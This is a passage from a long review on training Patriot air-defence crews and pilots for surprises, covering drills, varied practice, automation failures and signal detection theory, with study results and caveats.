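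The researchers gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that pilots must practise regularly: a stall, in which the wings lose lift; low-level wind shear, a sudden change of wind near the ground; and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each emergency both in the form they knew from training and unexpectedly, in circumstances more like a real flight. They responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected ones were less appropriate and varied widely.

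In routine training, pilots know that a stall is coming, so they get plenty of practice in the response but little in recognising the stall or deciding which procedure applies. Similarly, a Patriot crew that arrives for an exercise on anti-radiation missiles already knows from the title what the symbol on the display means. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed practice in working that out for themselves.

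The study had only eighteen pilots, but each faced both versions, so differences in ability between them cannot explain the result. It is less clear how much of the decline came from poor recognition and how much from the shock of surprise. These two problems call for somewhat different training. The study also did not test whether less predictable training would have helped.

Weapons crews may do worse than the pilots did. The pilots had practised the right response to every emergency they met, and needed only to recognise that it applied. An operator who meets a false track for the first time may have no practised response to use.

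### Fewer chances to learn on the job

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation makes it harder for operators to fill some of these gaps through experience at work. As Hawley and colleagues summarise her argument, beginners in a manual system start with simple situations and work up to harder ones. An automated system often doesn't require operators to take part in the ordinary cases, and sometimes prevents them from doing so. The first case that needs the operator may then be one that the computer has got wrong.

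Hawley and colleagues also draw on Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions. He argued in 2003 that "smart" technology can damage skill. Software that filters information can hide the cues an expert would use and keep beginners from seeing enough of them to learn which patterns matter. The technology can also make operators passive, so that they wait for the machine's answer and never learn to search for themselves.

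Suppose that, to make it easier to use, a console filters out flight data and shows the label "anti-radiation missile" instead. A trainee might see that label in a hundred exercises without ever examining the data behind it. The trainee would become very good at responding to the label but would learn almost nothing about how a missile's descent differs from that of a returning jet.

These are arguments from general experience with automation, and Hawley and colleagues give no measurements of lost skill among Patriot crews. Some evidence comes from airliners. In *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, Casner (2014) found that pilots who used automation kept their skills in scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft reasonably well. How well they kept the thinking skills needed for manual flying seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation.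 This is worrying for Patriot, where most of the operator's job is thinking and long shifts give crews few real decisions.

Training on the weapon's own consoles may not prepare operators either. Patriot has a built-in training mode, but Hawley reported in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) that it was unsuitable for developing expertise. Hawley and colleagues had earlier raised, as an open question, whether operators should first learn the work in a less automated setting, where they would have to make more of the judgements themselves.

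### How last year's surprise becomes a drill

If crews see too few odd cases at work, trainers can add some to the syllabus, but two of the limits that Rasmussen described will remain however well they write the scenarios: some faults are unknown, and engineers can only guess at the effects of others. A bad guess could even teach crews to look for the wrong signs. An abnormal event also becomes routine once trainers start teaching it, but they have more control over this problem.

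The last of Bilalić and colleagues' chess experiments illustrates how this might happen. They recruited twelve players who specialised in one line of play. The players all knew the standard plan, and knew that it was bad when one piece stood on a different square. They correctly solved a position of each kind. A new position then kept the piece on that square but included other changes that made the plan good again. Only four players, all grandmasters, found the right answer. Most of the players considered the plan but discarded it because of the feature that had ruled it out before.

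The chess players had turned the exception into another rule, and Patriot crews could do the same with a copy of the false track of 2 April 2003. Trainees also come to recognise scenarios that instructors reuse. Changing the map and the callsigns would not stop them from misapplying what they had learned, since the chess players could see that the position was new and still applied the old lesson to it.

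Teaching the events of 2003 is still worthwhile, because a crew that knows about them will probably do better if the same fault returns. But handling those events well shows only that the crew knows them, not that it could handle a situation it hasn't been taught.

Klein and Pierce argued in 2001 that this kind of success easily misleads crews. In the summary by Hawley and colleagues, crews who are good at the routines come to believe that they are experts and ready for combat. Klein and Pierce called this "experiosclerosis". Evaluations that score only routine drills reinforce the belief, since commanders see the same good marks as the crew. Klein and Pierce also criticised the Army's "crawl, walk, run" approach when instructors use it to keep trainees from making mistakes. Trainees learn quickly from failure as well as success, so a crew that never fails in training learns less than it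 could.

Hawley and colleagues do not report how many crews overrate themselves, but the pilot study shows how it could happen. An examiner who saw only the familiar versions of the three emergencies would have had little reason to doubt any of the pilots.

### What drills are good for

Drills are still useful. Bilalić and colleagues point out that making an action automatic through practice saves time and mental effort, which people can use for other parts of the task. An operator who has to think about which switch to press has less attention left for judging whether the track makes sense. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, also note that the narrowing of attention behind mental set ensures a fast response in familiar situations. Crews needed that speed when they faced real ballistic missiles in 2003.

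Drills suit equipment setup and the fixed procedures within an air battle. Deciding whether to abort a missile in flight takes judgement, but once the operator has decided, the action should be quick and automatic. A crew could therefore drill the abort procedure and use varied cases to practise the decision.

The strongest argument for drills is that adaptive expertise seems to need a base of routine expertise. In the chess experiments, the best players were the least likely to miss the better solution. Bilalić and colleagues also describe a study by Frensch and Sternberg in which deep changes to the rules of bridge gave experts more trouble than novices, yet the experts still played better under the new rules. Hawley wrote in 2011 that staff at a facility for advanced exercises often found that visiting Patriot crews needed extensive remedial training before they could use it. Those crews'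 problem was that they had yet to master the basics, not that excessive drilling had made them rigid.

All this supports keeping drills, but it does not show that more drilling makes a crew more adaptable. Bilalić and colleagues compared players who already differed in strength, so talent may account for some of the grandmasters' advantage. They attribute the grandmasters' flexibility to remembering many patterns with fine variations, which is an argument for broad experience, but a drill repeats much the same case every time. The airline pilots had solid routine skills and still did worse when a familiar emergency came unexpectedly, so routine skill is not enough, even if it is necessary.

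The claim that weapons crews need to rehearse expected cases rests mainly on analogy with other skilled work. The analogy is reasonable, because an operator who does not know what normal looks like can hardly notice something abnormal. But learning the expected cases takes time. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Donald Norman that a novice at a complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years full-time, to become an entry-level expert. An officer who qualified on Patriot in eight months had at most a third of that time, and every hour spent repeating known cases reduced the time left for unfamiliar ones.

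## Do unpredictable, varied scenarios prepare people for events they have not seen?

Crews have few hours to train for unfamiliar cases, so it matters whether practice on one surprise helps with the next. A Dutch experiment with 20 airline pilots tested this fairly directly. Half an hour of unpredictable, varied practice helped pilots a great deal when faults they had practised appeared in a new combination, but gave them no clear advantage with a different kind of fault.

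### Startle and surprise

Aviation researchers distinguish two reactions to an unexpected event. Startle is a reflex to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. It typically begins within a tenth of a second, with a blink and raised shoulders, and can grow into a general stress response if the threat persists, as Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Surprise is the reaction to an event that contradicts a person's expectations and that they cannot immediately explain. They then have to work out a new explanation, which takes mental effort.

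Startle and surprise can each occur largely without the other. Chen and colleagues found that, in a simulator, a lightning strike in forecast thunderstorms was startling but not very surprising, while a flight display that went black was surprising but not very startling. Similarly, a loud alarm in an exercise may startle a crew that knows what it means, and an unbriefed event may surprise a crew without any noise to startle them.

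The 26 professional pilots in this study flew eight scenarios while pressing a button to show whether the numbers they heard were odd or even. Their answers were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point of startle on a five-point scale, so moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would add only about a fifth of a second. Having to control the aircraft after an engine failure seemed to matter more, as answers were then 257 milliseconds slower than on a normal take-off, after allowing for startle and surprise.

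Surprise itself had no significant effect on speed or accuracy. The events may have been too easy to explain, so this result does not show that surprise is harmless. The study also tested reactions rather than training, so it provides no evidence on whether practice would help.

To make exercises hard to anticipate, trainers can make them unpredictable, meaning that trainees do not know when an event will happen or what it will be, or varied, meaning that trainees meet many versions of a problem. Exercises can be unpredictable without being varied, as when the same false track appears at a random moment in each one. They can also be varied but fairly predictable, as when a crew is told to expect ten different false tracks. The Science Board's phrase "unbriefed surprises" covers only unpredictability, but Rasmussen's warning that abnormal events become routine is a reason to want variety too.

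### What half an hour of varied practice did for pilots

*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) describes a training session that was both unpredictable and varied. The pilots had worked for airlines for about 17 years on average. They flew a simulator that behaved like a small twin-engine propeller aircraft, which was largely unfamiliar to them.

When one engine of such an aircraft fails, the other makes it turn and roll. The pilot counters this with the rudder and the ailerons, the wing surfaces that control roll. Below about 80 knots, air flows over the rudder and ailerons too slowly for them to overcome the force of one engine at high power. Adding power then makes the roll worse, though a pilot who is losing speed will naturally want to do it.

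Both groups of ten flew 14 practice runs, lasting about 30 minutes in total: six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over the runway with a rudder failure, and four low passes with an engine failure. The predictable group practised one type of run at a time, with little or no variation, and heard beforehand what would fail and how to respond. Every run was different for the varied group. The researchers changed the wind and the timing of the fault, added turbulence to the low passes, and switched to another type of run after every two. They told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained the fault and the remedy after the first run of each pair.

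The main test took place at a different airport. The right engine lost much of its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each fault separately but had not practised landing with both at once.

| Result in the main test | Varied group | Predictable group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Yes |
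| Power on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% | Yes |
| Share of the final stage flown with uneven power to steady the aircraft | 46% | 18% | Yes |
| Time to name the engine fault | 22.0 s | 20.5 s | No |
| Time to name the rudder fault | 10.9 s | 24.1 s | No |
| Surprise (1 to 5) | 2.5 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Startle (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.65 | No |
| Ease of understanding the events (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.1 | Yes |

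Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air, and another four landed off the runway. Three pilots in this group added power when the ailerons stopped working, which made the problem worse.

The difference in successful landings was 70 percentage points, but this is a rough estimate because each group had only ten pilots (95 per cent confidence interval about 27 to 87 points). The difference in engine power was also large, at about 1.3 standard deviations. However, the varied group was not clearly faster at naming the faults, and only 12 of the 20 pilots correctly named the rudder fault. The varied group's advantage seems to have come from understanding how power and speed affected the aircraft.

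Before the main test, both groups faced an unrelated fault in which the airspeed indicator began to fall behind the true speed by one knot every second after take-off. Pilots could discover this by checking other instruments. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups also gave similar ratings for surprise, startle and understanding.

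Landman and colleagues included this test mainly to check that the groups did not already differ in skill. It was also the closest the experiment came to testing a surprise outside the types of anomaly the pilots had practised, and varied training gave no clear benefit. Only nine pilots in each group provided usable times, so the data are compatible with anything from a 15-second disadvantage to a 50-second advantage. The test could easily have missed a moderate general benefit.

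The researchers made several changes to the training at once, so it is unclear whether the variety, the mixing of faults, or having to work out each fault before hearing the explanation helped. Three pilots in the varied group also lost aileron control during practice, so they had already experienced the main danger in the test, but the difference in landings remained significant without them. The test came soon after a short practice session, and neither group had trained to proficiency. Longer conventional training might have narrowed the gap, and the benefit of varied training might fade within weeks.

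A record in Delft University of Technology's repository, *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance in Surprise Situations*, seems to describe the same experiment, with 21 pilots, so it should not count as a replication. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* suggests that varied, unexpected scenarios could also reduce startle. The 2018 experiment supports this only weakly, because the varied group's lower startle ratings could have been due to chance.

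### Why worse practice can produce better results

During practice, pilots in the varied group generally took longer to name the faults, partly because nobody had told them what to expect. An instructor who compared the groups only on speed would have preferred the predictable training.

In *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argued that training should produce good long-term performance and the ability to transfer it to related tasks and changed conditions. They warned trainers against the common assumption that whatever speeds up improvement during the course will achieve both, citing experiments on learning movements and verbal material in which it failed. In *Being Suspicious of the Sense of Ease and Undeterred by the Sense of Difficulty*, Bjork (2018) recalls that they had also challenged the idea that training must match the conditions of the job in detail.

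Trainees can make the same mistake. Ghodsian, Bjork and Benjamin (1997) noted that people misjudge their own knowledge and abilities, and so may prefer a worse training method. But trainees don't necessarily dislike harder practice. Landman and colleagues' two groups rated their sessions almost equally enjoyable, at about 44 points out of 49.

Psychologists have several explanations for the benefit of mixed practice. Trainees who keep getting the same problem can keep one procedure in mind and reuse it, but when problems are mixed, they have to decide each time which procedure applies and recall it from memory, as they will on the job. Variety may also help trainees learn to tell important details from unimportant ones, if the unimportant ones change from case to case while the important ones stay the same. For example, instructors could show operators friendly jets labelled as missiles at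 different times of day and from different directions, but always descending towards a friendly base.

### Mixed practice in a judgement task

A Patriot operator's main job is to judge tracks, so evidence from judgement tasks may be more relevant than evidence from flying. Helsdingen, van Gog and van Merriënboer (2011) tested mixed practice in *The effects of practice schedule on learning a complex judgment task*. Volunteers read about crimes and rated how urgently the police should deal with each one, on a scale up to 100. After each practice case, the volunteers saw the correct rating. Helsdingen had already described the experiments in her thesis, *Training Complex Judgment* (2008).

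In the second experiment, 64 people practised rating 32 crimes. The correct rating depended on four clues, including whether the victim had died and whether the attacker had used a firearm. One group saw the cases in random order. The other began with cases that drew attention to the most important clue, then moved on to the others in stages. Everyone then rated eight new crimes without feedback. The random group's ratings were wrong by 10.8 points on average and the staged group's by 15.1, a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. The random group had done slightly worse during practice, but not significantly so.

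The first experiment, with 54 people, also tested the military idea of "train as you fight", in which practice events occur about as often as they do in real life. In one version, light injuries without a firearm made up 45 per cent of the practice and killings without a firearm only 3 per cent. In a later test on familiar cases, the average error was 3.1 points after random practice with all cases equally common, 4.6 after the realistic mix and 5.5 after staged practice. Only the difference between the random and staged groups was statistically significant. The realistic mix may have given people too little practice with rare cases, but the experiment was too small to show that it was worse than random practice with equally common cases.

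A realistic mix of tracks would give Patriot crews long exercises with hardly any doubtful ones, so instructors have good reason to make doubtful tracks more common. But how far a crew should trust a missile alarm depends on how common false alarms are, and a crew that learned the odds from such exercises might hesitate too long in a war with many missiles. This problem could not arise in the crime task, where each set of clues had one correct rating, however often it appeared. Instructors who add doubtful tracks should tell crews that they have done so, and teach the odds for the coming operation separately.

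The new crimes also used the same four clues as the practice cases, so people only had to apply a known rule to a new story. In a later experiment, Helsdingen and her co-authors tested 120 students on problems that differed more deeply from the practice cases. *The effects of practice schedule and critical thinking prompts* (2011) reports that random practice worsened performance during training but improved it on the new problems.

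Mixed practice does not always help. Helsdingen's thesis cites two studies of volleyball skills in which mixed practice made no difference to later test results. It also cites a review by Wulf and Shea, who found that people learned some very complex movements better by practising one version at a time. They suggested that mixing versions can overload people who are already struggling with the task. New operators may therefore need to learn the basic cases in an orderly way before instructors mix them.

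### Why surprise is hard to study

Researchers can truly surprise each participant only about once. After that, people know that something may go wrong and start to watch for it.

In the review *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) pooled data from 25 simulator studies in which pilots faced unexpected events, such as an aircraft on the runway or a warning light in the cockpit. The pilots missed 32 per cent of these events. They missed 50 per cent of events outside the window when the event was the first thing to go wrong in the experiment, and 23 per cent when something else had gone wrong earlier.

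Some of this difference may arise because more of the first-event studies used a display that draws the planned flight path as a tunnel, which tends to hold pilots' attention inside the cockpit. But if expectation causes even part of the difference, results from a second or third surprise make people look better prepared than they are.

Landman and colleagues' main test was the second surprise, after the false airspeed reading. They chose this order partly to even out the two groups' expectations. This made the comparison fairer, but the main test was less like a fault that occurs after months of normal flying.

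Even the first surprise in a simulator is probably milder than a real one. Inside Science, a news service, reported that pilots in simulator training can often guess what will happen because the sessions follow a pattern. Chen and colleagues expected their pilots to be hard to surprise, so they wrote more surprising scenarios than startling ones. They also played extra sets of numbers at uneventful moments so that the listening task would not give the events away. The pilots still knew they were in no danger.

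Researchers also have to check that the event surprised people. *The influence of surprise on upset recovery performance in airline pilots* (Landman et al., 2017) points out that Casner's study of familiar and unexpected emergencies did not report such a check. Without one, it is harder to tell whether surprise caused the pilots' poorer performance.

These problems make large studies necessary and expensive. Suppose half of conventionally trained crews handle a surprise correctly and better training would raise this to 70 per cent. If each crew faced one surprise, researchers would need about 93 crews in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement at the usual significance level. There were about 60 Patriot units in the 2003 war. Even if each had several crews, such a trial would take up much of the force. The army would also have to stop crews who had finished from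 telling the others what happened.

### From flying an aircraft to judging a track

The pilots in the 2018 experiment could easily tell that something was wrong because the aircraft became hard to control, and they all said afterwards that they had noticed. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little to warn them that the label was wrong. Practice in recovering from surprises may be of little use if the event does not surprise people.

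In the review by Wickens and colleagues, pilots missed 41 per cent of events that appeared on cockpit instruments, as events would on a weapons console, whether or not something had already gone wrong. Wickens and colleagues had expected a difference, and suspected that other variation between the studies had hidden it. If the result is right, telling operators to expect surprises will do little to help them notice one, and they will also need to know where to look. An operator would rarely miss a missile alarm, so this figure is more relevant to less obvious changes, such as a lost data link or a launcher that is no longer on standby.

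Pilots can also learn from their mistakes as they make them. If adding power makes the roll worse, a pilot may have time to reduce it again. An operator who fires at a friendly aircraft has at most a few moments to abort the missile, and one who holds fire against a real incoming missile may have no time to correct the mistake.

The pilots' test also had only one good outcome, a safe landing, whereas weapon operators can err by firing or by holding fire. A crew that had practised on many false alarms might spare more friendly aircraft because it fired less often, so evaluators would have to include real attacks among the surprises and count both kinds of error.

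The crime task is closer to air defence in that people had to weigh several clues to reach a judgement. Helsdingen's thesis gives the example of an air-defence officer weighing a track's speed, height, position, direction and identity. But her volunteers could take as long as they liked and faced no danger or surprise. The pilots faced pressure and surprise but had a different kind of task. The case for training weapons crews this way therefore has to combine evidence from both, because nobody in these studies tested this kind of judgement under pressure and surprise.

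The case for varied training is still good enough to justify changing how crews practise. It took the pilots no more simulator time than predictable training, although instructors would have to write more scenarios. There is much weaker evidence that practising on false tracks and misclassified aircraft would help a crew cope with, say, corrupted data from another radar. An army could test this by leaving one type of anomaly out of training and using it only to evaluate crews.

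## Does practising with automation that fails make operators better at catching its errors?

Psychologists in Berlin have run small experiments much like that test, using students and a simulated spacecraft instead of crews and missiles. They let some trainees experience one kind of failure in an automated aid, then tested them on that kind and on another. Those trainees became much better at catching the kind of failure they had experienced, but no better at catching the other.

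### An aid that misses faults

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) taught 24 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a spacecraft cabin. The system ran by itself but occasionally developed a fault, such as a leaking valve. An automated aid then raised an alarm, identified the cause and listed the steps for dealing with the fault. Students could check the aid's diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to log a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared.

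The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they learned to use the aid, practised on ten faults and then took a 100-minute test. The researchers warned everyone that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout practice. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter gave them feedback on which faults they had detected.

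In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80 per cent overlooked that fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed faults during practice. The aid later missed another fault, which 22 per cent of the first group and 18 per cent of the second overlooked. It misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups.

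In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when the aid was reporting nothing wrong, students who had met missed faults made about 19 checks a minute and the others about 14. Before ordering a repair, both groups looked at about 60 per cent of the readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis, which was the researchers' measure of how well they checked it.

### The first failure

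People are most likely to miss an automated system's first error after it has worked correctly for a long time, which researchers call the first-failure effect. The warned students had seen the aid handle 19 faults in a row before it first failed. They then seem to have learned about as much from that one failure as the other group had learned from two failures in practice. Pilots in the studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled showed a similar pattern, missing far more of the events outside the window when nothing had gone wrong before.

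Hawley and colleagues, citing work by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, attribute this to repeated success, which gives operators a false sense of security, so the more reliable the automation is, the more harm it does when it fails. Better software would therefore make failures rarer but the first one harder to catch.

The main benefit of meeting failures in training is that the first one happens in a simulator. The warned students who overlooked a fault soon had another chance, but a missile crew that overlooks its first failure may shoot down a friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled as a missile.

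The groups had only about a dozen students each, so one student could change a result by roughly ten percentage points. The difference at the first missed fault was still too large to attribute to chance. But the students were tested right after practice, so the result does not show whether the benefit would last through months of working with reliable automation.

### One kind of failure and another

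For every student, the aid had missed two faults in the test before it misdiagnosed the last one. Most still believed the diagnosis. They had apparently learned that the aid's alarm was unreliable without becoming any more doubtful about its diagnoses.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper that found the reverse. Trainees who encountered wrong diagnoses in practice later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been warned, but they did not check more while the aid was reporting nothing wrong. In both experiments, the experience helped only with the function that had failed.

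In another experiment, forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was either fully reliable, prone to missing faults or prone to misdiagnosing them, and were tested a week later. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults relied very heavily on the aid when it later gave a wrong diagnosis. Differences in trust between the groups disappeared during the test.

Keeping trust this specific has some benefit, because an operator who distrusted everything a system reported after one bad alarm would ignore a lot of good information. But it makes training more demanding, and Bahner and colleagues concluded that trainees need to experience failures of every automated function.

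On Patriot, a missed fault would be a real missile that never appears on the screen, and a wrong diagnosis would be a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile. The Tornado was lost to a wrong diagnosis. Exercises in which the system overlooked missiles would teach crews to look for missiles when the screen is empty, but this evidence suggests they would do little to make crews question a missile symbol. It is less clear whether practice with mislabelled aircraft would help crews catch false tracks. In both cases the system wrongly reports a threat, but the causes differ and crews would need different checks.

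Students would not catch every wrong diagnosis by checking more readings. During the first nine faults, those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 per cent of the relevant readings, while those who followed it had looked at 49 per cent. Yet about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, distinguish three ways operators can miss an aid's error. They may not look at all the relevant information, may see that it contradicts the aid and discount it, or may look at it without taking it in. Telling operators to check more addresses only the first problem. The chess experts who kept looking at the same squares while sincerely searching for another solution seem to have had something like the third problem.

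The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis also varies widely. Manzey and colleagues report 21 per cent in their laboratory's study of training with wrong diagnoses and about 75 per cent in the study with missed faults. The difference can't simply be credited to the training, because the two studies were separate experiments and the 21 per cent includes people who had only been warned.

### Why more overrides are not better judgement

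A crew that has often seen Patriot make mistakes will probably overrule it more often. This would save friendly aircraft but could also let real missiles through. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people separate real signals from false ones, helps distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion.

Suppose each missile alarm leaves the operator with some doubt. False alarms cause more doubt on average than real ones, but the two overlap because some real missiles look odd and some friendly aircraft look a lot like missiles. The operator rejects an alarm when the doubt exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the gap between the average doubt for false alarms and the average for real ones, measured in standard deviations. The calculation assumes that doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both types of alarm.

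Take a hypothetical operator who rejects 20 per cent of false missile alarms and 2 per cent of real ones before training. On a bell curve, 2 per cent of cases lie more than 2.05 standard deviations above the average, so the threshold is 2.05 above the average doubt for real alarms. By the same reasoning, it is 0.84 above the average for false alarms, because 20 per cent of them exceed it. The gap between the two averages is therefore:

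d′ = 2.05 − 0.84 = 1.21

After training, the operator rejects 60 per cent of false alarms and 20 per cent of real ones. The threshold is now only 0.84 above the average for real alarms. It is 0.25 *below* the average for false ones, since more than half of them exceed it. This gives:

d′ = 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09

The operator now rejects three times as many false alarms, but is slightly worse at telling them from real ones. The increase came from a lower threshold for rejecting any alarm. An operator who learned to reject 60 per cent of false alarms while still rejecting only 2 per cent of real ones would be better at telling them apart, with a d′ of about 2.3.

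Whether the lower threshold is an improvement depends on the war. The table applies both sets of rejection rates to two cases from the earlier alarm example: a sky full of friendly aircraft, with 41 false alarms and nine real ones, and a heavy missile attack, with one false alarm and 100 real ones.

| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| **Mostly friendly sky** | | |
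| Friendly aircraft fired on | 33 | 16 |
| Missiles let through | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Correct decisions | 34% | 64% |
| **Heavy missile attack** | | |
| Friendly aircraft fired on | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Missiles let through | 2 | 20 |
| Correct decisions | 97% | 80% |

In the mostly friendly sky, the training almost doubles the operator's correct decisions, though the operator is no more discerning than before. In the missile attack, an operator with the same training lets through 18 more missiles and spares less than half an additional aircraft on average. An evaluator who tested crews on only one of these cases could easily misjudge the training.

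The lower threshold might well have been right for Iraq in 2003. But a commander could get much the same effect by ordering crews to hold fire more readily, and could reverse the order when the threat changed. An order cannot raise d′, so training that does is more valuable than training that only lowers the threshold.

To tell the two effects apart, researchers have to test people on both correct and wrong advice, and they need many judgements from each person. Even if an operator judged 50 false alarms and 50 real ones, the estimate of d′ would be uncertain by at least half a point either way, so researchers could learn little about one person's discernment from a single exercise.

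### What the training studies improved

Several studies have instead taught people when an aid is likely to be wrong, which takes fewer resources. This is the idea behind situation-specific trust. *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003) describes a simulation in which air traffic controllers used an automated tool to look for conflicts between aircraft. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so when certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. One group learned this in a short briefing beforehand.

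The briefed controllers trusted the tool less in the difficult scenarios, as intended, but they did no better overall. They were more likely to report both real conflicts and ones they only perceived, which Masalonis describes as a shift in bias, meaning that their threshold for reporting was lower. A controller who reports too many conflicts mostly creates extra work, but an air-defence crew that became quicker to see threats might fire at more friendly aircraft.

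A study for the US Federal Aviation Administration had a more encouraging result. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, asked 16 volunteers with no experience of the work to send flights around bad weather. In most scenarios a tool recommended one or three routes for each of five flights, and the volunteers had four minutes to choose. The quality of the recommendations depended on the direction of the flights and on which of two algorithms the tool used. All the volunteers knew that the tool's reliability would vary, but only half saw three extra slides explaining how to predict it and kept a reference card.

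The two groups chose equally good routes when they had few other tasks, but the group with the extra slides chose better ones when they had many (p = 0.010). Presumably the other group had time to compare routes themselves in the quieter scenarios, but had to rely on the tool in the busy ones without knowing when that was safe.

The improvement looks more like better judgement than mere distrust. The tool usually recommended the best route in half of the scenarios with recommendations and never did in the other half, so a person who always rejected its advice would have lost points when it was right. The improvement is relevant to weapons crews because it appeared under time pressure and the volunteers could work out before each scenario began how far to trust the tool.

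The study was small, however, with eight people in each group, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). The volunteers also had an unusually clear rule, because they could tell from the direction and the algorithm exactly when the tool would do badly. An operator who knows that Patriot sometimes makes errors on return routes still has to judge each aircraft on such a route.

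Bahner and colleagues do not say how many nonexistent faults students reported in the Berlin study, so their results do not yield a d′. The extra checking is still a good sign. A student who looks at a tank level can find out whether the aid is right, so checking can improve discrimination without making students more inclined to reject the aid's advice.

Patriot crews cannot always check in this way. The students had independent readings that could expose the error, and they could check them repeatedly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also checked, but the aircraft's transponder did not reply, which seemed to confirm the mistake. If the available information cannot distinguish a friendly aircraft from a missile, a crew that has learned to doubt the label can only change its threshold for firing.

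### How often the aid should fail in training

Frequent failures give trainees more practice in catching errors, but may also teach them to expect too many. One experiment offers some evidence on how much the failure rate matters. Forty people trained for three hours on a process-control system that was either fully reliable or 50 per cent reliable, then worked with one that was either fully reliable or 60 per cent reliable. The training system's reliability had little effect on their performance or complacency. People grew complacent when the test system was fully reliable.

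This suggests that a few simulator sessions in which the automation fails may not keep a crew alert through months in which it works well. The experiment does not settle the matter, because participants could choose how much of the work to automate, which Patriot crews mostly cannot. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues, failures had a stronger effect than good experience did, so a few failures may be enough to change how people behave, although the change may need renewing.

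Operators may also come to distrust automation too much. *Humans and Automation* says that false alarms are a common reason people neglect automation, and that designers often set alarms without considering how rare the real danger is. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. One explanation is that they expect a machine to be perfect, so they weigh its mistakes heavily.

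Patriot operators have to use the system, but they can still hesitate over its advice. If they spend half a minute doubting that a ballistic missile is real, they may have no time left to respond. This is another reason to include real attacks in exercises with many false alarms.

Even well-designed practice is unlikely to remove the problem. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, concludes that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. It found both problems in experts as well as beginners. The Berlin results are compatible with this. Experience of missed faults greatly reduced the number of students who overlooked the first one in the test, but about one in five still did.

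### Target recognition and immediate feedback

*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* also examined a military task, in which people search for underwater mines with the help of automatic target recognition. Participants who were told how often the system raised false alarms trusted it more than the others did. Their readiness to report a mine also stayed much the same whether the system's false alarm rate was low or high, while the uninformed participants' readiness changed with that rate.

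Honest information about errors therefore need not destroy trust, which should reassure commanders who worry about telling crews how often their weapon is wrong. The information also seems to have kept the system's tendencies from influencing people's thresholds. But a steady threshold does not guarantee better detection, and participants were worse at telling mines from other objects with the high-false-alarm system than later in the same session, when they worked without a system.

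*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports an experiment in which immediate feedback on their decisions was apparently not enough to make participants rely on an aid at the right times. The aid's reliability changed from one block of trials to the next. Its initial reliability affected how much participants trusted it, but their trust did not follow the later changes. Their performance, however, rose and fell with the quality of the aid.

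Mistakes are much easier to correct in mine searches and repeated laboratory trials than in a firing decision. A searcher can often examine a doubtful object again before anyone acts on it, and a participant who accepts bad advice gets another trial. A Patriot operator may have less than a minute to make an irreversible decision that could endanger either an aircraft's crew or people on the ground. Patriot crews also get much less feedback, since most may go through a war without a single false alarm.

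## Can judgement for unfamiliar situations be taught directly?

In the Berlin experiments, trainees learned to doubt whichever function had failed and kept trusting the others. A crew trained that way would need practice with every kind of failure, including kinds that nobody has met yet. Some trainers have therefore tried to teach people how to reason about a track that does not make sense, whatever the cause. The US Navy tested one such course in two trials. Officers who took it noticed more evidence against their own conclusions, but in each trial their conclusions became more accurate in only one of the two test scenarios.

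### Testing the story behind a track

Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) based the course described in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* on interviews with naval officers. They analysed nine incidents in which an officer had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent. Either choice can be a mistake. USS Vincennes fired on an airliner, while a year earlier the frigate USS Stark had held its fire against an Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors.

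Experienced officers recognised most situations at once. When the stakes were high and they had time, they also checked what they had recognised. Cohen and colleagues turned this habit into four steps:

- Story: assume that the first assessment is right, and spell out what must have happened already and what should happen next.
- Test: compare the story with the facts, and try to explain whatever does not fit.
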